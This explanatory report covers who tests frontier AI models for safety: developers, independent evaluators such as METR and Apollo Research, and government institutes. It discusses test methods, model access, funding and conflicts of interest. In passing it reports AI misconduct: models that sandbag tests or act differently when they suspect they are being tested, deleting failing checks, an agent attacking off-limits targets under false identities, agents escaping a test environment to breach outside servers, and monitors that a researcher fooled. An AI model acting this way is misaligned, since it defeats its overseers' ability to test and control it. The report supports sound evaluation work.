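# Who Can Test Advanced AI for Safety: Developers, Independent Evaluators and States

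## What does it take to test an advanced AI system?

AI safety testing uses experiments to find out what harm an AI system could do, or help someone do, and whether its protections work. Most attention goes to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that train these models, known as developers, test them before release and usually report the results in a document called a system card. A handful of independent organisations and a few governments also test them.

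Britain and the United States each set up a government AI Safety Institute in 2023. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was set up inside the standards agency NIST, which was already under a presidential order to produce benchmarks for harmful capabilities and guidelines for red-teaming. In November 2024, ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, formed what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network sets out shared methods in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

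### What a test can measure

An evaluation is a structured test of a model, and it can measure capability, tendency or the strength of safeguards.

A capability test measures whether a model can do something and how reliably. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, which are typical, the tester builds a small computer system, hides a string of text (the "flag") inside it, gives the model software tools, and records whether the model breaks in and finds the string. The tasks require skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, though UK AISI cautions that they cover only some of what a real attack needs.

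A tendency (or propensity) test measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way when it could behave otherwise. For example, a tester might give a model a programming task that cannot be completed honestly, then count how often the model deletes the failing checks and reports success. The International Network lists disabling failing checks among the shortcuts evaluators should watch for.

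A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. The tester asks for help with a crime, gets a refusal, then rewords the request or splits it into steps that look harmless. Both methods still work some of the time, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

These measurements are easy to confuse. When a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, its safeguards have worked, but the tester still doesn't know whether the model could explain it correctly. Developers therefore tend to test capability before safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, describes a two-stage process in which a developer checks whether a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability and, if it does, adds safeguards and tests them.

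Tests differ in method as well as in what they measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks marked in a fixed way, so a tester can run many items with little effort and compare models. A second language model often does the marking, using a rubric that human experts wrote. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and choose each move based on what the model just did. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, describes experts either working through the specified steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or starting from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and seeing how far the model gets. Red-teaming examines a model in more depth than a benchmark but covers fewer cases, and the experts usually try each scenario only once.

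Because of the cost, UK AISI planned to run quick automated tests first and use the results to decide whether more expensive tests were needed. The automated tests would take a few days. A worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of hand-tailored testing with some red-teaming. A very worrying result would lead to several weeks of full red-teaming, perhaps with a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only, say, a search engine. If an automated test misses a problem, nobody runs the more expensive tests that might find it. UK AISI considered how often this happens an open question.

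### Why a failed test proves so little

A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task in a fair test can do that task, but a model that fails may still succeed when another tester uses a different prompt, different tools or more computing time.

Testers call the work of drawing out a model's abilities *elicitation*. They reword the prompt, adjust settings, train the model further on similar problems, get around its refusals, or build "scaffolding", which is software that lets the model browse the web, handle files or make repeated attempts. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR found that on certain tasks requiring a series of actions, results varied much more with elicitation than with model version. An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a CAPTCHA or a crashed server. *Open-World Evaluations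 for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for small tests in which a person clears such obstacles.

The best numbers concern computing time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. They measured the budgets in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Scores kept climbing well past the normal cut-off in mathematics, in some software work and in cybersecurity. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* draws out what this means for a tester:

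- About 8% of its cyber tasks fell only once a model had at least 10 million tokens to spend.
- A simulated network attack that would take a human expert some 20 hours defeated every model with a budget under 30 million tokens.
- With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could do cyber tasks of about two hours' human work with 80% reliability. With 50 million, the figure was about 14 hours.

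A government that tested the same models on the smaller budget would have been wrong by a factor of seven. On a medical benchmark, though, every model levelled off within the normal budget, and extra computing seems to help most where a model can check its own work. In the cyber runs, the models also received feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded, which is reasonable for hacking, where an intruder can tell when a break-in has worked, but less so for many other tasks. But McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, so even their high scores probably understate what the models can do.

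Models have underperformed strategically on the tests meant to characterise them, according to research cited in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). The International Network warns that a model's behaviour may also shift when something in the input suggests a test, even when the model's written reasoning never mentions one.

Errors can also inflate a score, which then is no longer a lower bound on the model's ability. A model may have seen the questions during training or found the answer file in the test environment. Testers may also have tuned their prompts on the same questions they used for the reported score. The International Network calls this last mistake one of the most common and consequential, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions untouched until the final run.

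One successful break-in proves that an AI system's safeguards have a weakness, but a week of failed attempts doesn't prove they are secure, because another team might succeed, or the same team might with more time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to the same problem in ordinary computer security, where testers imitating a state's hackers may fail to break in and the real hackers may later succeed.

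*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* proposes that developers should at least publish the result of a test as a lower bound, along with the test conditions, so that others know what was not tried.

### What the tester can see

How close a tester can get to the true figure depends a lot on access. Brundage and colleagues sort access into four kinds, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, work out what testers can do with each.

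| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs, reads outputs | Whether the model does a dangerous task when asked; the more obvious holes in its safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also a partial view inside, such as the probability the model gave each word | More exact estimates from fewer runs; some weaknesses that questioning misses |
| White-box | Also the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), architecture and all internal activity | Hidden abilities, backdoors, signs of deliberate underperformance |
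| Outside-the-box | Training data, logs, documentation, internal test results, helpful-only versions | What the model may have picked up in training; whether the developer's own tests were sound; ability without refusals |

A helpful-only model is a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers can use it to check whether a model lacks a dangerous capability or is only withholding it. If this version does not explain nerve-agent chemistry, the reason is unlikely to be a refusal. UK AISI considers access to such a version, and the ability to switch off other safeguards, essential for high-quality testing.

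Black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their results depend on which ones they think of, and they may never find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour). Grey-box access partly helps by letting testers read the probability of a given answer directly, instead of asking the model hundreds of times and counting. Some grey-box arrangements also let testers train the model further on chosen data, which can reveal behaviour that prompting does not.

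White-box access should be the best kind for testing. On open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, researchers have used it to find harmful behaviour that questioning the models had missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model. Developers have reason to be cautious about granting it, because even word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design.

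A tester who knows how much of the training data dealt with dangerous biology knows where to probe. With access to the developer's internal records, including full test reports, the tester can also spot a poor method or a result that appeared only with the safeguards switched on.

People use the labels loosely. Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only models and the model's written reasoning as extras within black-box access, because the tester is still only asking questions, while Brundage and colleagues place both outside it. A company's use of the term "black-box testing" therefore doesn't establish whether the testers had these extras.

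Testing also takes time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A few days is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to build new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

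### Who does the testing

In first-party testing, a developer tests its own model. The developer knows the system best and has full access to it, but also wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues describe how this can pressure safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

A deployer, such as a bank or a recruitment firm, uses someone else's model in its own products or operations, so it has narrower questions to answer. A recruitment firm wants to know whether the tool overlooks strong candidates or approves weak ones, and has little reason to test whether it helps with bioweapons. Field testing, in which people use the system in realistic conditions, suits this kind of question. NIST (2025) combined it with model testing and red-teaming in a pilot programme.

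A third-party evaluator is neither the developer nor the deployer. Third-party evaluators are valued for their independence, but they do quite different jobs. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may check the developer's tests, apply their own methods, or provide expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Evaluators hired for the last job work more or less as part of the developer's team, so their third-party status is little reason to put extra trust in the results.

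It also matters whether the tester is evaluating a model or verifying a claim about it. Evaluation starts with an open question, such as how good the model is at breaking into networks, while verification checks something a person or company has already asserted, using evidence that does not rest on their word. If a developer reports that its model falls just below a danger threshold, a verifier can rerun the same tests with the same prompts and scoring. If the claim is about how much computing power went into training, questioning the model cannot settle it, and the verifier needs records. Charnock and colleagues mention that METR received a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The statement is useful, but it falls short of verification because it still rests on the company's word.

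Even with all of this, evaluators cannot certify a system. After its first year, UK AISI considered the science of testing too young for anyone to declare a system "safe".

### Evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity is the staff, compute, model access, secure facilities and authority that an organisation needs to test a model and act on the result. Having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. For example, anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading it, but a ministry with neither engineers nor suitable computers will learn almost nothing from the file.

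Testing an advanced AI system takes subject experts as well as programmers. Someone who knows biology has to write the biology questions and judge the answers. Scores also mean little without a human comparison. UK AISI timed human experts on over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

Evaluators need a lot of compute because of the lower-bound problem. One of the cyber benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues used has 71 tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt reaches the limit, testing a single model takes almost 18 billion tokens. Third parties generally have a fraction of a developer's compute, and the International Network does not specify which tests an evaluator with less compute should drop.

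Evaluators need secure facilities because good ones accumulate dangerous material, including unreleased models, methods for defeating safeguards, and sometimes a version of a model that the tester has deliberately made riskier than the original. UK AISI limits each group of staff to the information it needs, and uses code names for the companies and for each pre-release test.

Authority is the power to obtain a model, publish test results and delay or stop a release. It is the requirement that is hardest to buy with money. Brundage and colleagues found that developers still decided whether to give outsiders access, usually under confidential contracts, and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The British and American institutes have found problems that developers then fixed before release, but under these arrangements the developers decided whether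 to fix them.

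## How much of the testing do developers do themselves?

Developers do about two-thirds of the testing themselves, judging by what they publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, an average of nearly five per card. Outside organisations were behind the other 166 or so, an average of just over two per card. Many of these organisations work for several developers.

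The share of testing that developers do themselves depends on who counts as the evaluator, because one organisation may write a test and another may run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford policy paper, acknowledges that the two jobs are sometimes hard to separate. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, one virology test uses 322 questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, but OpenAI runs the test, marks the answers and decides what to publish. Counting such a test as external raises the outside share, even though no outsider handled the model.

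A simple count also gives a multiple-choice quiz the same weight as weeks of red-teaming. The 519 evaluations in 75 cards average about seven per card, but the GPT-6 Astra card alone contains several dozen. Either most cards contain far fewer evaluations or the researchers grouped related tests together.

The count's biggest limit is that it covers only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose. Developers run tests that they leave out of system cards, and outsiders often work under confidential contracts. Unpublished internal testing is probably much more extensive than unpublished outside testing, since developers test a model repeatedly during training and most outsiders see it only near the end. If so, the real internal share is well above 68%.

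### Bias and other social harms

For social harms such as bias, outsiders do more testing than developers. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later sources, mostly from third parties. It scored them on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, uneven performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of data labellers and content moderators. A score of 0 meant no mention of the topic, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little on the method, and 3 enough detail to make sense of the result. Developers averaged 0.72 and third parties 2.62. The 2026 version draws on 248 third-party sources and finds the same pattern.

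Part of that gap comes from how the researchers gathered their sources. A developer's report scores zero on every topic it skips, while an outside paper on bias was included because it covers bias. The researchers also limited outside sources to peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. So the third-party score mostly reflects how well outsiders write up the tests they chose to do, while the developers' score also reflects tests that developers never did or never reported.

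The two studies barely overlap. Reuel and colleagues left reports from UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research out of their scores because those reports mostly deal with other dangers, such as biological weapons. The studies suggest that outsiders do a lot of work on bias but much less on dangerous capabilities before release. The most likely reason is access, since anyone can ask a released model about nurses and engineers and count the stereotyped answers, but testing an unreleased model for bioweapons knowledge requires the developer's permission.

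Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the training cost or who moderated the content. Just 12% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour. Some reporting has also got worse. Meta earned full marks on bias for its OPT model in 2022 and for the first two Llama models, but only 1 out of 3 for Llama 4 in April 2025. In anonymous interviews, one developer's representative described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies keep quiet about environmental costs to avoid looking bad. The researchers held few interviews and don't treat them as representative, but the comments offer a possible explanation for the decline other than technical difficulty.

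### Inside one system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's risk policy, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons to test it thoroughly.

OpenAI did most of the testing itself. Its staff tested refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), medical advice, factual errors, deception, and whether a monitor could catch the model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. They ran ten biology evaluations and six hacking benchmarks, and supervised Astra as it attacked a browser and an operating system. Astra compromised the operating system within 12 hours. They also ran five evaluations of whether the model could speed up AI research, an area where the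 card contains no outside results. Outsiders would struggle to build some of these tests, because one uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments and another uses the company's hardware.

Five named outside organisations and four unnamed firms tested the model. The named ones were SecureBio, UK AISI, Apollo, Gray Swan (which builds automated attacks on AI systems) and Irregular (a security lab).

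| Tester | Subject | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | A version with safeguards on | Estimated 8.5% attack success within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol |
| UK AISI | Attacks on off-limits targets; sabotage of safety research; how easily monitors could read the model's reasoning | Included raw written reasoning; limited time | Attacks on off-limits targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs; no unprompted sabotage |
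| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and tasks; refusals | Pre-release, helpful-only and safeguarded versions | Its highest virology scores so far; 82.9% of requests that should be refused were refused |
| Irregular | Hacking | Isolated test environments; type of model access unspecified | 86 of 226 challenges solved on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
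| Four private firms | Jailbreaks | Grey-box, with feedback on which safeguards blocked an attempt | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

SecureBio got the widest choice of model versions, but OpenAI describes no outside test that used the model's weights. OpenAI's own red-teamers could read the model's reasoning and the internal policies behind the safeguards, which OpenAI says gave them a significant advantage in finding weaknesses.

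The evaluators also had little time. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra but considered this weak evidence, partly because it had only a few days for testing and partly because Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested. UK AISI couldn't finish testing how well monitors work when the model acts as an agent, taking a series of steps with software tools.

Even so, UK AISI found a problem that a similar test by OpenAI had missed. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, off-limits target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits target in 55% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, but Astra never did. UK AISI also used hard hacking problems, but in a simulation that made it look as if someone had accidentally left internet access on. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after outside targets, for example by inventing false identities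 to slip malicious code into a public software project. When UK AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did this in only 2 of 500 runs.

The 60 runs are hard to interpret because Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, and UK AISI was still investigating whether that affected the model's behaviour. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's clean result, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. OpenAI itself warns that its zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. Still, a developer that had only the internal test would have seen less reason for concern.

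OpenAI and SecureBio got similar results when each tested Astra on SecureBio's virology questions. Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's run, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as correct. It scored 57.8% in SecureBio's run, which left out refused questions. An expert at about the 80th percentile would score 31%, so Astra outscores that expert whichever method is used.

### How the developers compare

Comparing developers is difficult because they publish different things. They routinely report scores in reasoning and coding, but report safety benchmarks less consistently and for fewer models, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The social-impact study at least applies one scale to everyone. These are the average scores, out of 3, for developers' own reports:

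| Developer | All seven topics | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Google | 1.17 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Z.ai | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.14 |

The averages include models that are several years old, which makes Meta look better than it otherwise would. Scores differ among the Chinese developers, with DeepSeek slightly above OpenAI and Z.ai last of the seven. The study's main comparison omits Alibaba, although outsiders have tested its Qwen models more than any other Chinese family. It also omits Elon Musk's xAI, which makes xAI the hardest of the big American developers to rank.

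The order changes for catastrophic risk. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify, test for and respond to such risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would reach 54%, so developers could close much of the shortfall by adopting measures already in other developers' frameworks.

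Most of the frameworks focus on dangers the company has already thought of, such as biological weapons and hacking, and make almost no commitments to find new ones. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues also found that developers favour phrases like "may consider" for big decisions such as pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment. These scores measure promises on paper, and a developer could test far more than its framework requires, or less.

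Developers disclose very little about the size of their testing teams. OpenAI doesn't say how many people tested GPT-6 Astra, but it does report that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks took an estimated 200,000 hours of chip time, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents. A thousand such chips would need more than eight days to do that, and the figure excludes the computing used by the models that made the attacks. Comparable figures don't seem to exist for the other developers, so there is little basis for ranking them by the size of their safety teams.

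### Should developers test their own models?

The best argument for self-testing is that developers can see things that others can't. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's work with earlier models and simulated how Astra would have handled the last step of each. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, which includes deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of them, or about one in 1,600. An outsider with 500 of these tasks would have roughly a three-in-four chance of seeing no serious misbehaviour.

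Developers also understand their own tests well enough to notice when one has gone wrong. In one biology test, Astra had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number from a label containing the words "single_true". OpenAI then retired the test, partly for this reason.

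Developers use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments and train other models, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Outsiders can hardly assess the risks of this without direct access to the company's systems. Before a model is widely used within the company, the developer is often the only one testing it. OpenAI, for example, required Astra to pass alignment tests before most of its staff could use it.

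But these advantages mostly come from access, which a developer can share. OpenAI could let an outside team replay the same 54,218 tasks, under supervision if necessary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes something similar, with evaluators working inside the company, and pilots have already taken place. The risk is that the company still sets the terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that such evaluators may end up serving the developer's needs rather than the public's.

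The main objection to self-testing is the conflict of interest. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that companies can't credibly evaluate their own AI systems, for the same reason that they can't audit their own accounts or approve their own drugs. The paper accepts that developers' self-evaluations are often sophisticated and transparent, but it offers its own evaluation method as the solution, so it isn't neutral. Brundage and colleagues add that even honest people in close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings.

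Drug companies run trials of their own drugs and firms draw up their own accounts, but neither has the final say. The comparison with AI therefore supports adding outside checks, not taking testing away from developers. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, also describes third-party assessment as a complement to internal work.

Developers also have selfish reasons to look for problems, since they can lose money and customers if a flaw surfaces after release. They do publish bad news, such as OpenAI's report that Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors and that the company probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it secretly underperformed on tests.

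Self-interest only helps where a failure would hurt the company, though. One developer's representative told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The researchers' scores fit this. Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, where failures embarrass the company, and hardly mention poor conditions for content moderators, which rarely embarrass anyone.

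Developers' conflict of interest probably does more damage by influencing how they choose, prepare for and judge tests than by leading them to fake scores. They choose the tests and, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes, adjust their training in response to benchmark results, so a good score may partly reflect training for the test. They also decide what counts as a pass. OpenAI used four current tests to judge whether Astra could help an expert create a new biological threat, and set the thresholds itself after consulting outside experts. Astra stayed below the danger threshold on all four, so OpenAI decided that Astra didn't need the strictest biological safeguards.

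That may well have been the right decision. OpenAI is open about how hard the thresholds were to set, and it was willing to put Astra in the top category for hacking. But its leaders approved the launch based on a fuller internal report on the safeguards, and the public gets only a summary.

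## Who are the independent evaluators, and how independent are they?

A small group of organisations does most of the outside testing of frontier models. A January 2026 estimate put the whole field at a few hundred full-time staff worldwide, including those at government institutes. The private evaluators are concentrated in the United States and Britain, where every founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators, was based.

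| Evaluator | Base | What it mainly works on |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Berkeley, California | What AI agents can do on their own, and whether developers could lose control of them |
| Apollo Research | London | Deception and sabotage by models |
| SecureBio | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Biological risks |
| Irregular | United States and Israel | Hacking |
| Gray Swan | Pittsburgh | Automated attacks on models and their safeguards |
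| FAR.AI | Berkeley, California | Weaknesses in safeguards |
| Transluce | San Francisco | Tools for examining how models behave |

METR, SecureBio, FAR.AI and Transluce are non-profits. Irregular and Gray Swan are companies. Irregular announced $80 million in venture capital in September 2025. Apollo started in 2023 on charitable grants.

Larger firms are also starting to evaluate AI systems. Anthropic's evaluators now include the consultancy Accenture as well as METR and SecureBio, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its own clients.

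METR publishes the most about itself. It began as a project of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. Its website lists 27 technical and six operations staff, and it also has leaders and policy staff. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is more than $2 million for each of the 33 technical and operations staff, though donors may pay it over several years. METR also hired researchers, policy staff and a chief operating officer in the spring (*Progress Report*, 2026), so the January estimate for the field is probably a little low now.

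### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on fees from developers has a reason not to upset them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the funding behind the evaluations in system cards and found that developers fund some of the evaluators that help test their models. The rest of the money comes from a few charitable, corporate and government funders, which recur more often than chance would explain, so several evaluators could shrink at once if one big donor lost interest. These findings don't include undisclosed payments.

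METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include foundations, pooled charitable funds, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Because UK AISI both funds METR and evaluates models itself, the two may be less independent of each other than they appear when a system card lists both as outside testers.

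Developers give METR a lot of free tokens, which matter because large tests use so much computing. In autumn 2026, METR used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data, in an assessment of Anthropic itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The tokens give a developer some leverage, but probably not much more than it already has as the only source of its unreleased models, since METR could buy computing time elsewhere.

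Outsiders may be unable to see all of these relationships. METR sorts information, including on funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels of secrecy, from public to restricted even within the organisation (METR, 2026).

Charitable funding creates a different problem. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the donors behind many evaluators also fund policy groups that campaign for more evaluations. These groups are in effect lobbying to create work for evaluators that share their donors.

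Evaluators funded by donors who worry about AI may overstate its dangers, while those that depend on developers' fees may understate them. Leicht adds that alarming results attract press coverage, and that developers sometimes welcome them too, because they make a model sound capable.

Leicht proposes that for-profit firms run the tests while government institutes or civil society groups decide which tests to order. That would separate the people doing the evaluations from those arguing that evaluations should be compulsory. Developers would also no longer be the customers, but only if governments or charities paid for the tests.

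Leicht acknowledges that for-profit evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Dan Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while he was involved in Gray Swan. The conflict eventually ended, but Leicht thinks it had already reduced political support considerably.

### Personal ties

People in this field tend to know each other. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure and compares METR with an accounting firm. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges argues that, by that standard, METR would probably have to turn down work on Anthropic.

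The most awkward case is METR's investigation of a group of OpenAI's agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Around the same time, an Anthropic employee left to work at METR.

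Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a charitable movement that has long worried about AI risk. The companies reply that AI research has always been a small community and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to testing its models.

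This reply has some merit, since few people outside these companies have trained a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. That would reduce conflicts of interest, but in a field of a few hundred people it would also keep some of the best-qualified testers out of work for a while.

### What evaluators can see and publish

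Even an evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a developer needs its permission to test an unreleased model. Because developers grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Chan thinks this dependence leads to short testing periods and limits on usage. An evaluator that expects to need access to the next model may also soften its criticism of the current one, even if the developer never threatens it or asks it to.

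Contracts can also keep results from the public. METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the results would affect the models' release. METR asked people not to call this work auditing.

METR got better terms in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models, read the models' reasoning and see private information on how the companies used and monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could reveal but had no control over the rest of the text, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

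METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It didn't think they could hide a large one from a company that was actively looking. METR could reach this conclusion partly because the companies told it about incidents they hadn't made public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

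That statement is useful because readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. An evaluator who has seen the hidden text can at least tell them whether it matters.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had its deepest access at Anthropic. In October 2025 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

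When Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again saw the unredacted version, and it also judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Also in March 2026, METR published the results of a test in which one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attacks almost immediately, so METR thinks a current model, whose reasoning is visible, would find it very hard to carry out such attacks undetected.

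METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this. METR (2026) later published an updated review alongside the original. The update anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

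The largest assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around 15 interviews, and looked at internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

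During the assessment, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised, but it can still require redactions, as EconoTimes emphasised.

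METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

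The private evidence clearly added to what Anthropic had published. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less reassuring, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

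METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that the figure was so close to two.

These reviews count against the claim that METR simply approves whatever Anthropic does. They don't resolve Gyges's other two objections, that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, on a question about the entire company's research. If METR finds that Anthropic has crossed a threshold, it can only publish that finding.

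Anthropic also decides when outside review happens. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request an external review of the risk report. The Trust had not done so for the August report, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator working with a developer also depends on the developer's employees, who know where to look and can explain the data. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely such employees can talk.

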